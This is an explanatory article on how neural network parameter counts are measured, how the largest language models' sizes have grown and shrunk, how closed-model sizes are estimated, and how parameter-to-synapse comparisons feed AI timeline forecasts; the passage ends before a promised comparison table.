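# Neural network parameter counts and AI timeline forecasts

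## Parameter counts, timelines and the question that joins them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets their values. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a network's size. An AI timeline is a forecast of when some advanced level of AI will arrive. Forecasters have long disagreed about whether parameter counts help predict that date. If you learned today how large the biggest networks would be in six years, should you change your forecast, and by how much?

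### Counting parameters

*Neural networks*, a page from Google's online machine-learning course, contains a network whose parameters can be counted by hand. It has three inputs, four hidden units (the units between input and output) and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies each input by its own weight, sums the products and adds a number called the bias. It therefore has four parameters, three weights and a bias, and the four hidden units have 16 in total. For example, if the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, the weights 0.5, −1 and 0.25, and the bias 1, the unit's value is 0.5 − 2 + 0.75 + 1 = 0.25. The output unit does the same with the four hidden values, using four weights and a bias, which brings the network's total to 21 parameters.

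Training runs the network on examples, measures the error, and slightly adjusts each of the 21 parameters in the direction that reduces the error. Bigger networks are trained the same way, but the
parameter count grows faster than the width. With ten times as many inputs and hidden units (30 and 40), the network has 40 × 31 + 41 = 1,281 parameters, about 61 times as many.

The little network also shows why one shouldn't read too much into a parameter count. As Google points out, every step in it is linear (just multiplying and adding), and a chain of linear steps is itself linear. So its 21 parameters can express only what a network with no hidden layer could express with four. The other 17 add nothing unless the designer puts a nonlinear function between the layers, such as one that turns negative values into zero, and that function need not add any parameters.

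Most of the argument about size concerns language models, and nearly all of those are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which is roughly a much wider version of the small network above, including its nonlinear function. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb that the parameter count, N, is about 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, so the rule gives about 1.47 billion parameters.

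That rule leaves out the embedding, the table that turns each piece of text into a list of numbers. For GPT-2, the table adds about 80 million parameters, or 5%. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues excluded it because their trends came out cleaner that way, whereas the later Chinchilla scaling study counted all parameters. The choice makes a significant difference only for small models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source language models, lists 379 billion parameters for the largest member and 376 billion without the embedding and output tables. For the smallest, the figures are 1.08 billion and 0.88 billion, so the full count is more than a fifth higher.

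### Dense models and mixtures of experts

A much larger ambiguity comes from mixture-of-experts models. Dense models use all of their parameters for every input, while these leave most of theirs idle. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes how the designer replaces the feed-forward block in each layer with several parallel blocks, called experts, and adds a small router. For each token (a unit of text, often a word or part of one), the router scores every expert. Only the few top-scoring experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. A model's total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses for one token.

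Mixtral 8x7B, an openly released model from December 2023, has eight experts per layer and uses two of them for each token. It has 47 billion parameters in total, of which about 13 billion are active. The six idle experts account for the difference of 34 billion, so each expert has about 5.7 billion parameters across all the layers, and the remaining 1.7 billion or so are shared. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a different breakdown, with 5 billion shared and 5.25 billion per expert, but that would put the active count at 15.5 billion. The *Guide* is right that computation per token depends on the active count, while memory depends on the total, because the next token may need any of the experts.

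The gap has since widened. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lists 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters in the model card for its V4 Pro. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes Kimi K3, released in July 2026, as the largest open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) up to then. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but runs only 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so it uses 104 billion parameters per token, under 4% of the total.

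The clearest comparison is between two models in the *K2-Horizon* family. One is a dense model with 34.8 billion parameters in total, and the other is a mixture of experts with 37.4 billion. Excluding the embedding and output tables, the dense model uses 32.2 billion parameters per token and the mixture of experts uses 4.7 billion. Which model is larger therefore depends on the count used, since the mixture of experts has slightly more parameters in total but uses about a seventh as many per token.

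### Tokens and training compute

Developers also measure training data in tokens and write the number used in training as D. Kaplan and colleagues collected text containing 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. This ratio varies with the model's vocabulary. The smallest *K2-Horizon* model has a smaller vocabulary than the others, so it breaks the same text into more tokens.

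Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. For a dense language model a short formula gives it approximately:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Kaplan and colleagues explain where the 6 comes from. Running the model forward on one token uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so it takes about 2N operations. Working backward from the error, to find out how each parameter should change, takes about twice that, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, and multiplying by the number of tokens gives the training compute. For the smallest K2-Horizon model, with 0.88 billion parameters outside the embedding and output tables and 5.03 trillion tokens in its main training phase, the result is about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP.

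The training compute formula is an approximation that omits the part of the attention cost that grows with the length of text the model processes at once. This part is small for a wide model processing short passages and larger for a narrow one processing long passages. For a mixture of experts, N must be the active parameter count. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) likewise bases its compute measure on the parameters each token activates. Using Kimi K3's total parameter count would overstate its training compute about 27-fold.

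N and D enter the formula in the same way, so making a model 100 times larger increases training compute as much as training it on 100 times more text. A parameter count alone therefore doesn't determine training compute, even roughly. A model with GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters could be trained in a small run or a very long one.

### What a timeline forecast is

A timeline is a probability distribution over dates, though people usually quote it as a single year. A hypothetical forecaster might give 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 75% by 2080. Her median is 2045, and the remaining 25% covers dates after 2080 and "never". News about model sizes might double the 10% and barely change the median, or make the median earlier and leave the 2030 probability unchanged. "My timelines got shorter" could describe either change. A commenter on *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism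 Forum, similarly complains that people plan too much around a median year for AGI and too little around a distribution over various events.

A probability distribution over dates also needs a defined event, and forecasters use several. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. High-level machine intelligence, a term from surveys of AI researchers, usually means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AGI, artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, though most versions involve matching people across a wide range of intellectual work. These events could happen decades apart. AI that automated scientific research might transform the economy while people were still better at plumbing, and machines able to do every job might change little for years if governments kept them out of most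 jobs. A forecaster who gives 2040 for transformative AI may therefore agree with one who gives 2050 for high-level machine intelligence.

The problem arises even among surveys that look like repeats of one another. According to a survey write-up that MarkusAnderljung quotes in *All of MarkusAnderljung's Comments + Replies*, Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up in 2019 to an earlier survey of AI researchers, but reworded many of the questions and changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence. Their dates are therefore not directly comparable with those from the 2016 and 2022 surveys. In a comment on *Enough about AI timelines*, MarkusAnderljung picks a different kind of target, the dates of the most important decisions about building transformative AI. Many of those decisions would presumably come before the system itself, so their timeline should run earlier than one for its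 arrival.

### The 2019 question

In 2019 somebody thinking of writing a paper for GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, asked the readers of an online forum how important model sizes were to their timeline predictions. The poster wanted to know whether readers' timelines would get shorter or longer, and by how much, if they found out that:

- the largest published neural networks, by number of parameters, would grow 10,000-fold in the next six years;
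- they would grow 100-fold;
- they would grow 100 times less, or 100 times more, than the reader had expected;
- they would grow 10 times less than in the previous six years.

A 100-fold increase over six years means growing about 2.2-fold a year, or doubling every 11 months. A 10,000-fold increase over the same period requires growth of 4.6-fold a year, or a doubling every five and a half months. Starting from GPT-2's size, these increases would result in models with 150 billion and 15 trillion parameters.

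The 100-fold and 10,000-fold conditions fix an amount of growth, so the answer depends on what the reader already expected. Someone who expected 1,000-fold growth would see 100-fold as a slowdown. The conditions that put growth 100 times above or below expectation remove that dependence by fixing the size of the surprise. The comparison with the previous six years requires a view of past growth, which the poster tested separately with a bonus question. The poster asked readers to guess, without looking it up, how much the largest published models had grown between 2012 and 2019, and how much they would grow in the next six years.

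The poster asked readers to hold all else equal if possible, with the same compute, memory, algorithms and data available. (This fits poorly with C ≈ 6ND, since a larger N at fixed compute requires a smaller D.) Readers were also asked to assume that any slower growth would come from developers being unable to build larger models, not from losing interest. The second condition is sensible because if developers stopped enlarging their models after finding a better use for the money, slow growth in size would not be a sign of slow progress.

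Finally, the poster told readers to ignore "conditional execution models", which use only small parts of themselves at a time. Mixture-of-experts models fit that description, and they already existed in 2019. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) traces the design to a 2017 paper by Shazeer and colleagues. The poster gave no reason for the exclusion, but a plausible one is that a developer can multiply the stored parameters of such a model with little extra arithmetic per token, so the parameter count could rise sharply without a similar rise in anything else. The exclusion may have seemed minor in 2019, but the same survey calls mixture-of-experts the main way production systems now separate a model's capacity from the compute needed to run it. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 both fall outside the question as written.

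The post briefly gave two reasons to expect model size to matter. First, projects such as GPT-2 had recorded high but diminishing returns to larger models, and the curves looked like power laws, in which each doubling of size cuts the error by about the same percentage. Second, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and others had informally compared a model's size to the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, in a brain. The poster noted that synapse count goes with brain size and that brain size has high returns. Two people whom the poster considered authorities had also said, in some form, that model sizes matter a lot. These points don't support any particular shift in dates, and the poster, who was happy to take quick answers without explanations, did not claim that they did.

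Model size could bear on a timeline forecast in at least four ways, each of which needs different evidence. Size can be a target. If networks match people once they have as many parameters as a brain has synapses, a forecaster can extend the growth of models to that number and read off the year. Size can also be a cause of performance. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the parameter count, N, multiplies a model's loss (its prediction error) by about 0.95, as long as data and compute are not the bottleneck. It can be an input to a compute model, in which the forecaster assumes a size for a transformative system, converts it into FLOP, and estimates when somebody will be able to pay for that much compute. Or it can be evidence about developers. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov guesses, without inside information, that Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5, the largest flagship models when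 he wrote, probably had several trillion total parameters. He connects that size to the machines needed to serve such models efficiently, with several terabytes of fast memory in each linked group of chips and a power supply in the high hundreds of megawatts. Used this way, the count is indirect evidence about developers' chips and money, so a forecaster who already knew which chips they had would learn little from it.

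## How large the largest published models have been

The 2019 post's bonus question, about how much the largest models had grown since 2012, was hard to check at the time. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) was, to its authors' knowledge, the first study of size trends across different kinds of model. The team, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, had gathered the parameter counts of 238 models from the 1950s to 2022.

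A model qualified for the dataset if it had any of the following: more than 1,000 citations, accepted historical importance, a record result on some benchmark or task, or a place in an important product such as a search engine. When a paper described several sizes of a model, the dataset included only the largest. About 80% of the models date from after 2010, so the early part of the trend is based on few data points.

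Villalobos and colleagues fitted straight lines to the logarithm of model size. R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

| Period | Models | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2018 | 109 | 40 months | 0.62 |
| 2018 to 2022, all models | 129 | 4 months | 0.31 |
| 2018 to 2022, below 20 billion parameters | 102 | 8 months | 0.25 |
| 2018 to 2022, above 70 billion parameters | 27 | no trend | 0.00 |

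Before 2018, model sizes grew from about 10 parameters to about 30 million, which *Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap* rounds to seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten). By 2022 they had reached 2 trillion. The paper describes this as another five orders of magnitude, while its summary on Epoch's website gives four. The figures may differ because the endpoints are 4.8 orders apart, but doubling every four months for four years gives only 3.6. Most of the acceleration was in language models. Vision models took until 2022 to grow by seven orders of magnitude.

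Models also grew faster in the years just before 2018 than the 40-month doubling time suggests. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, a 2021 predecessor with 139 systems, estimated by eye that sizes doubled every 18 to 24 months from 2000 until some point between 2016 and 2018. The paper notes that its sample tended to include models built to test how large a model could be, and papers that made the parameter count easy to find. Both tendencies would raise the estimated growth rate if they became stronger over time.

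### The gap between 20 and 70 billion

From 2020 the dataset has many language models below 20 billion parameters, a fair number above 70 billion, and hardly any between. To test whether this gap could be due to chance, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that model sizes follow an exponential trend with random scatter. They simulated 238 models with the real dates, recorded the widest gap with at least ten models on each side, and repeated this 10,000 times. They put the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at about 1 in 100,000.

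That number is weaker evidence than it looks. Ten thousand runs are too few to measure the probability of such a rare event directly, so the number must involve some extrapolation. For language models alone, where most of the gap lies, the probability was 0.02. Even that somewhat overstates the evidence, because Derek Jones had noticed the gap before anyone designed the test.

One explanation that Villalobos and colleagues favoured is the extra engineering needed to train models above about 20 billion parameters. Training takes more memory than storing the parameters, because it keeps extra numbers for each one. A single GPU of the time had room to train one or two billion parameters, and a machine with 8 or 16 GPUs could train about 20 billion. Beyond that, a developer usually had to split the model across machines with slower connections between them, which meant rewriting a lot of code.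 A team that had done this work might as well go far past 20 billion. However, the practitioners whom Villalobos and colleagues wrote to didn't name this threshold as a major factor in their decisions. EleutherAI, a research collective, did cite the related fact that one GPU could run a finished model of 20 billion parameters but not one of 40 billion.

The other explanation is that developers were competing with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as the largest earlier language model. Anyone who wanted to beat it at generating text needed either a similar size or a new idea, while anyone with a different goal could stay small. Consistent with this, most models above the gap set records in English or Chinese text generation, while those below it often handled other languages or tested new methods. The paper presents this as the best-supported explanation, but Word2Vec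 is a counterexample. That system, which dates from the early 2010s and represents words as lists of numbers, was also ten times larger than its predecessors, and no gap followed.

Villalobos and colleagues expected the gap to disappear within a couple of years, and it has. Mixtral 8x7B, with 47 billion total parameters, and the two mid-sized K2-Horizon models fall within that range. The bottom row of the table shows a more lasting result. After one developer raised the record tenfold in 2020, very large models did not get larger over the next two years. A few early mixture-of-experts models made sizes in this group appear to shrink, but without them the trend for language models is flat.

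### Typical models and record-holders

A trend line through all notable models estimates the size of a typical notable model in a given year, whereas the 2019 question was about the largest. The typical size and the largest size can follow different trends for years. For example, if twenty teams publish small, specialised models, the average size falls but the largest size on record doesn't change.

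The record also depends on how many models are published. Even if sizes always varied around the same average, the largest of 100 models would tend to be larger than the largest of ten. Epoch's dataset has 109 models for the 66 years to 2018 and 129 for the next four, so the record would probably have risen somewhat even if the typical model had stayed the same size.

There are so few record-holding models that a single unusual one can change a trend line fitted to them alone. The largest version of Word2Vec, for example, had around 10 billion parameters in 2014. If it is included, the record hardly moved between then and late 2019, but if it is left out, the record rose steeply over the same years. Villalobos and colleagues excluded it as an outlier, which is reasonable because it is essentially a huge lookup table for words. The largest system in Epoch's 2021 collection, a Facebook recommender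 system with 12 trillion parameters, raises the same problem because most of the parameters in such systems are also in lookup tables.

Records also never go down, so a chart of them would miss the fall in the size of the leading language models after GPT-4.

### The reversal after GPT-4

*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), published in Epoch's newsletter in December 2024, described how the growth in parameter counts had reversed. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters. GPT-3, two years later, had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many. GPT-4 came two years and nine months after that and had ten times as many again, going by the usual figure of 1.8 trillion, which OpenAI has never confirmed. Had growth continued at even the slower of these two rates, a leading model would have had about 8 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Erdil instead estimated that GPT-4o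 had about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

Some of his evidence came from open models. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 2, dense models with 70 and 123 billion parameters, outscored the original GPT-4 on a range of benchmarks. Smaller models could therefore do what had recently required a very large one, though this doesn't show that OpenAI and Anthropic had also moved to smaller models.

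Erdil estimated the size of the closed models from their speed and price. To produce a token, chips have to read the parameters involved from memory and do arithmetic with them, so on the same hardware a larger model is slower, more expensive or both. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4. It charged $30 for GPT-4 Turbo, which gave each user at most about 55 tokens a second, and $10 for GPT-4o, which gave 100 to 150. Using a model of serving costs and assuming that a suitable chip costs $3 an hour, Erdil estimated that GPT-4 would have to shrink to about an eighth of its size, or roughly 200 billion parameters, to run comfortably at over 100 tokens a second for $10 per million. He thought this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

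The estimate of 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has weaker support. Anthropic served the model at about 60 tokens a second for $15 per million tokens, and Erdil conceded that a very well-optimised system might serve the original GPT-4 at that speed and price and break even. His conclusion that Sonnet was much smaller assumes that Anthropic made a healthy profit on each token. That is plausible, but without that assumption there is little reason to accept the 400 billion figure.

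Erdil attributes the shrinking of developers' best models mainly to demand. Developers pay to train a model once, but they pay to serve it every time somebody uses it. Usage grew so quickly after ChatGPT and GPT-4 that it made sense to train a smaller model on more text than was usually recommended, which raised the cost of training but made tokens cheaper to serve. Meta did this with Llama 3 70B, which used more training compute than Llama 2 70B but was the same size. Developers also used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. Erdil suspected that both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were made this way.

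Developers had also changed how they used compute. The Chinchilla study recommended fewer parameters and more training text for a given amount of compute than Kaplan and colleagues had. Reasoning models then made a low cost per token more valuable, because a model may write ten tokens of working for every token the user sees. Developers had also begun to spend compute on generating better training text, which gave them a use for a larger budget besides enlarging the model.

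For all these reasons, size can fall while capability rises. A forecaster who saw only the parameter counts for 2023 and 2024 might have wrongly concluded that progress had stalled. The 2019 post's condition that any slowdown would come from an inability to build larger models also failed to hold. Erdil estimated that 2024 hardware could serve a model with around 100 trillion parameters at 10 to 20 tokens a second, for about $3,000 per million tokens. He doubted that many customers would pay this, since it was approaching the cost of hiring a person.

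Erdil didn't expect models to keep shrinking, because the change of recipe could happen only once, demand was unlikely to jump like that again, and better hardware makes larger models more affordable. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He also gave a 60% chance that frontier models would then grow less than tenfold over three years.

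The 60% forecast runs until about 2028 and looks good so far. Ten times GPT-4's reported size is 18 trillion parameters. Kimi K3, released more than three years after GPT-4, has 2.8 trillion, only about 1.6 times as many as GPT-4, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, slightly fewer than GPT-4. Unverified figures are higher, at 3.5 trillion for Qwen 3.8 and 10 trillion for Claude Mythos, but these are also below 18 trillion. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both open models, use fewer parameters for each token than GPT-3, which used all 175 billion of its parameters in 2020.

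The 80% forecast is harder to score because it is about GPT-5 and Claude 4, whose developers haven't disclosed their sizes. Checking it requires some way to measure a model's size from outside the company that built it.

### Estimating size from what a model knows

Speed and price depend on chips, software and profit margins as well as on the model. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to avoid these factors by asking models obscure factual questions. A model can't work out the year a minor museum opened by reasoning, so it needs to have stored the fact. Earlier experiments suggest that a network can store only about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that knows more obscure facts should have more parameters.

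Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Many ask for the founding year of an institution or place. Others name a computer scientist and ask for that person's field along with a paper, system, employer or co-author. Six reference models of increasing size define the tiers. A question goes in the tier of the smallest reference model that answers it correctly, or in the seventh tier if none does. Li dropped questions that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong, judging them probably ambiguous.

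In the revised version of the paper, Li gave the test to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line:

score ≈ 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + constant

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to the score. The line fits well, with an R² of 0.91. Li estimates a closed model's size by finding the point on the line that matches its score. When he left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the true size. The 90% interval is about a factor of 3.2 in either direction, which corresponds to an error of only 8 points in the score.

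For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicted the score better than the active count, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This makes sense if the facts are spread over all the experts, including those inactive for a given token. The method therefore estimates total parameters and gives little information about the number used per token.

A comparison of two closed models shows how sensitive the method is. GPT-5.5 scores 82.6%, which translates to 4.7 trillion parameters. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 61.9%, or 20.7 points lower. At 15.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters, that difference is a factor of 20, which puts Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li doesn't believe this estimate, and it isn't credible. Recent Opus models decline to answer much more often than their predecessors, and the test scores a refusal the same as not knowing the answer. For cautious models, the estimate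 is at best a lower bound.

Li also tested whether newer models store facts more efficiently by adding release date to the regression for 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. For models of the same size, the score rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. The "densing law", a claimed trend in which the size needed for a given level of capability halves every three and a half months, would have required a rise of 1.29 points a month. The results clearly rule out that pace for factual recall, but not slower progress. At the top of the interval, a model could still match one about 1.8 times larger from the year before.

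Models of a fixed size have become better at reasoning, gaining about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions. A given parameter count therefore still indicates roughly the same level of factual recall as it did in 2023, but it is a much weaker guide to reasoning ability. This is discouraging for timeline forecasts based on parameter counts, because most forecasters presumably care more about reasoning.

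### How far to trust the estimates

The first version of Li's paper, from spring 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and got about 1.5 trillion.

Most of the difference came from one step in the scoring. Li deducted a point for each wrong answer, but his code then raised any negative tier score to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This floor helped small models most because they often guess wrong. It therefore made the line relating score to size shallower, so the same lead in score implied a larger lead in size. Ten extra points implied 4.8 times as many parameters with the floor, but only 2.3 times as many without it. Sturb and LawrenceC also removed 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers, many of them about researchers who share a name with another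 researcher.

The corrected version is not obviously better. Removing the floor cut the R² from 0.92 to 0.82 and widened the 90% interval from a factor of 3 to a factor of 5.7. One commenter asked why anyone should prefer a scoring rule that predicts the known sizes less well. But the corrections did improve the estimate for Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and is the largest model of known size in their tables. The original method estimated 3.1 trillion and the corrected one 680 billion. Since the dispute is about the largest models, I think this result favours the critics, but it is a single model.

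In both versions, factual recall at a fixed size showed almost no improvement over time, and this held in every variation that Sturb and LawrenceC tried.

They claimed only that the estimate depends heavily on choices like these, not that 1.5 trillion was right. Li agreed. In his reply, he tried different penalties and calibration sets, with and without the floor, and got estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. He conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

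The revised paper deducts nothing for wrong answers, so no score can fall below zero and the floor no longer matters. It also drops 89 faulty questions. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is now 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The revision fixes the mismatch between paper and code, but the estimates still depend on the choice of scoring rule. Li chose the new rule because it is simple, and several other rules fit the open models about equally well while giving sizes for closed models that differ two- or threefold. The critics' 1.5 trillion is at the bottom of the new interval, and the original 9.7 trillion is still inside it.

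Estimates have varied even under the same rule. Li's reply included a run with no penalty, which put GPT-5.5 at 7.6 trillion. According to the revised paper, removing the faulty questions changed such estimates by less than 5%, so most of the fall to 4.7 trillion must have another cause, perhaps the changed set of calibration models. Very few open models above a trillion parameters are also available to calibrate the top of the line. Kimi K3 came out after Li's data ends, and its size is public, so testing it would be a good check.

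In the revised test, GPT-4 scores 68.6% and GPT-4o 65.4%, which correspond on Li's line to about 630 and 390 billion parameters. These estimates support the direction of the reversal, but suggest that the model shrank by a factor of 1.6 rather than Erdil's 8. The three-point difference in scores is well within the method's error, so this is weak evidence against his figure. His 80% forecast remains unsettled because GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion parameters fall within Li's intervals for both GPT-5 (614 billion to 6.3 trillion) and Claude Opus 4.1 (265 billion to 2.7 trillion).

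### Growth in the six years after the question

Between 2019 and 2025, the largest dense language model of published size appears to have grown by a factor of about 65. This comparison starts with Megatron-LM, an 8.3-billion-parameter model that Nvidia described in September 2019, and leaves out Word2Vec for the reason given above. Microsoft and Nvidia reached 530 billion parameters with Megatron-Turing NLG in October 2021, and Google reached 540 billion with PaLM in spring 2022. PaLM appears to have kept the record for dense models of published size through 2025.

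M6-10T, a mixture-of-experts model from 2021, has 10 trillion total parameters, the most of any language model that Villalobos and colleagues cite. Megatron-LM is a dense model, so comparing the two mixes different kinds of model. Shazeer and colleagues had already described a mixture of experts with 137 billion parameters in 2017, so the record for total parameters was much higher than Megatron-LM's 8.3 billion when that model appeared.

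| What is counted | Start | End | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense models only | 8.3 billion | 540 billion | 65-fold |
| Mixtures of experts only | 137 billion | 10 trillion | 73-fold |
| Dense at the start, mixture at the end | 8.3 billion | 10 trillion | 1,200-fold |

The poster excluded mixtures of experts, so the answer to the question as written is growth of about 65-fold, or one doubling a year. This is somewhat below the poster's 100-fold condition. Mixtures of experts, compared only with each other, grew by a similar factor. The 1,200-fold figure comes mainly from changing what is counted halfway through.

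Measured growth also depends heavily on the starting date. The record for dense models grew 360-fold from GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but only 32-fold from Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion in February 2020. A forecaster repeating the question would need to name the starting model.

None of Epoch's trend lines would have predicted 65-fold growth. Over six years, a doubling time of 40 months gives a factor of about 3.5, 8 months about 500, and 4 months about 260,000. Nearly all of the growth came in the first two and a half years, and the record for dense models then stayed the same. Hardware doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, since Villalobos and colleagues noted that 3,072 GPUs were enough to train a trillion-parameter transformer.

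## Comparing parameters with synapses in the brain

A growth rate gives a date only if there is some size to reach. The human brain is the obvious candidate, and the argument for using it goes like this:

1. Brains are generally intelligent, so general intelligence is physically possible.
2. A brain stores what it learns in its synapses, by strengthening some connections between neurons and weakening others.
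3. Parameters do the same job in an artificial network.
4. So a network with as many parameters as a brain has synapses could be about as intelligent as a person, and the year when networks get that big is a forecast of when such intelligence will arrive.

Geoffrey Hinton has put forward the first three steps in interviews. He said in O'Reilly's *Adapting ideas from neuroscience for AI* that researchers should look at the brain because it is the only thing we know of with general-purpose intelligence. He told Nicholas Thompson, in an interview that NewsLab reposted, that the brain "has to work by learning the strength of connections". In MIT Technology Review's *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020), he said the brain has about 100 trillion "parameters, or synapses", as if the words were interchangeable. The fourth step appears in Time's 2023 profile of Hinton, which estimated that AI systems could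 have 100 trillion connections in less than five years at the current rate of growth.

Comparisons between species give the fourth step some support. Animals with more neurons tend to be more intelligent, and a human brain has about 1,000 times as many as a mouse's. Elephants and whales have larger brains than people, but primates' neurons are more densely packed than those of most large mammals. Hinton thinks brains work in much the same way across species. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), he says that anyone who really understood a rat would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, though he adds that the psychologist Steven Pinker disagreed. These comparisons are all between brains, so they don't show how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse.

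### Counting the synapses

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Roughly 16 billion are in the cerebrum, and most of the other 70 billion are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. The number of synapses is much less certain. Estimates for pyramidal neurons, the main type in the cortex (the cerebrum's outer layer), range from 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. Multiplying by 16 billion gives between 16 and 160 trillion synapses in the cerebrum. The true number may be nearer the low end, because other cortical neurons probably have fewer synapses.

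The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons but perhaps only half a trillion to two trillion synapses. Nearly all its neurons are granule cells with around five synapses each, or 350 billion in total. It also has about 15 million Purkinje cells with 10,000 to 100,000 synapses each, which add between 0.15 and 1.5 trillion. Including the cerebellum in an estimate that assumes 1,000 synapses per neuron would therefore inflate it, from 16 trillion for the cerebrum alone to 86 trillion for the whole brain.

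Hinton usually puts the number of weights in a brain at 100 trillion, but in *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview with Robinson from about 2016, he said it was about a thousand trillion, ten times as many.

### Turning the count into a date

GPT-3, published in mid-2020, has 175 billion parameters. The range of 16 to 160 trillion synapses is 91 to 914 times larger. A forecaster at the time could have divided the logarithm of that gap by the logarithm of the annual growth:

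| Growth in model size | Reaches 16 trillion | Reaches 160 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold a year | 2.0 years (mid-2022) | 3.0 years (mid-2023) |
| 2-fold a year | 6.5 years (late 2026) | 9.8 years (early 2030) |

The forecast date depends more on the assumed growth rate than on the synapse count. A tenfold error in the synapse count moves the date by one year at the fast rate and 3.3 years at the slow one, while switching between the rates moves it by 4.5 to 7 years. Both rates were defensible in 2020. GPT-3 was over 100 times larger than GPT-2, released little more than a year earlier, but between 2019 and 2025 the record parameter count for dense models doubled once a year on average.

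Anyone who believed all four steps of the argument should also have reacted very differently to the two growth figures in the 2019 question. Growth of 100-fold from GPT-2 still falls short of the low estimate for the brain by a factor of at least 100. Growth of 10,000-fold reaches that estimate almost exactly, so hearing the larger figure should have moved their forecasts much earlier.

Hinton's interview with Robinson shows how quickly such extrapolations go wrong. He said that researchers at the time struggled to train more than about a billion weights, as many as in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and that in five years they would manage a trillion, as many as in a cubic centimetre. This was a good forecast, since by the end of 2021 the largest dense language model had about half a trillion parameters and one mixture of experts had far more than a trillion. Hinton didn't extend the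 trend further, but another five years of 1,000-fold growth would have brought networks to his thousand trillion in about 2026. Kimi K3 is about 360 times smaller than that. Growth is also behind Time's extrapolation, since Kimi K3's successors would have to be 36 times its size by 2028 to reach 100 trillion.

A large parameter count alone isn't enough for general intelligence. By 2021, the number of parameters in Facebook's recommender system had reached three quarters of the low estimate for synapses in the brain, but the system was clearly not a general intelligence.

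### Is a synapse worth one parameter?

Synapses are noisy, and each one can probably hold only a few bits of information. A parameter may not hold much more. Developers usually train parameters with 16 or 32 bits of precision, but the experiments behind Li's size estimates suggest that a network stores only 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

A more important advantage of artificial networks is that they reuse their parameters. A transformer applies the same parameters at every position in a text, and many vision networks apply the same small set to every patch of an image. A brain has no obvious way to copy the strength of one synapse to another, so it may have to learn to detect an edge separately for each part of the visual field. If so, one parameter could replace many synapses.

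But a synapse can do things that a parameter normally can't. It changes on several timescales at once, whereas the parameters of most networks stay fixed after training. According to O'Reilly, Hinton first thought in 1973 about giving an artificial system similar abilities, but didn't publish a major paper on the idea until 2016. The branches of a neuron may also combine their inputs in complicated ways, for example by letting one synapse block another, and it is unclear how many parameters imitating this would take. The neuron's own adjustable properties, such as the threshold at which it fires, matter much less, since even five per neuron would be negligible next to 1,000 synapses.

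Artificial networks may also learn differently from brains. They use backpropagation, which works backward from the error. Hinton told AIhub that he had long tried to work out how a brain could do this, and was beginning to think that it probably doesn't. If the brain uses another procedure, and one of the two gets more out of each connection, then equal numbers of parameters and synapses don't imply equal ability.

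One way to estimate the exchange rate is to compare parts of the brain with networks that do similar jobs. The table below uses the low figure of 1,000 synapses per neuron, rough estimates of each part's share of the cortex, and networks from around 2022.

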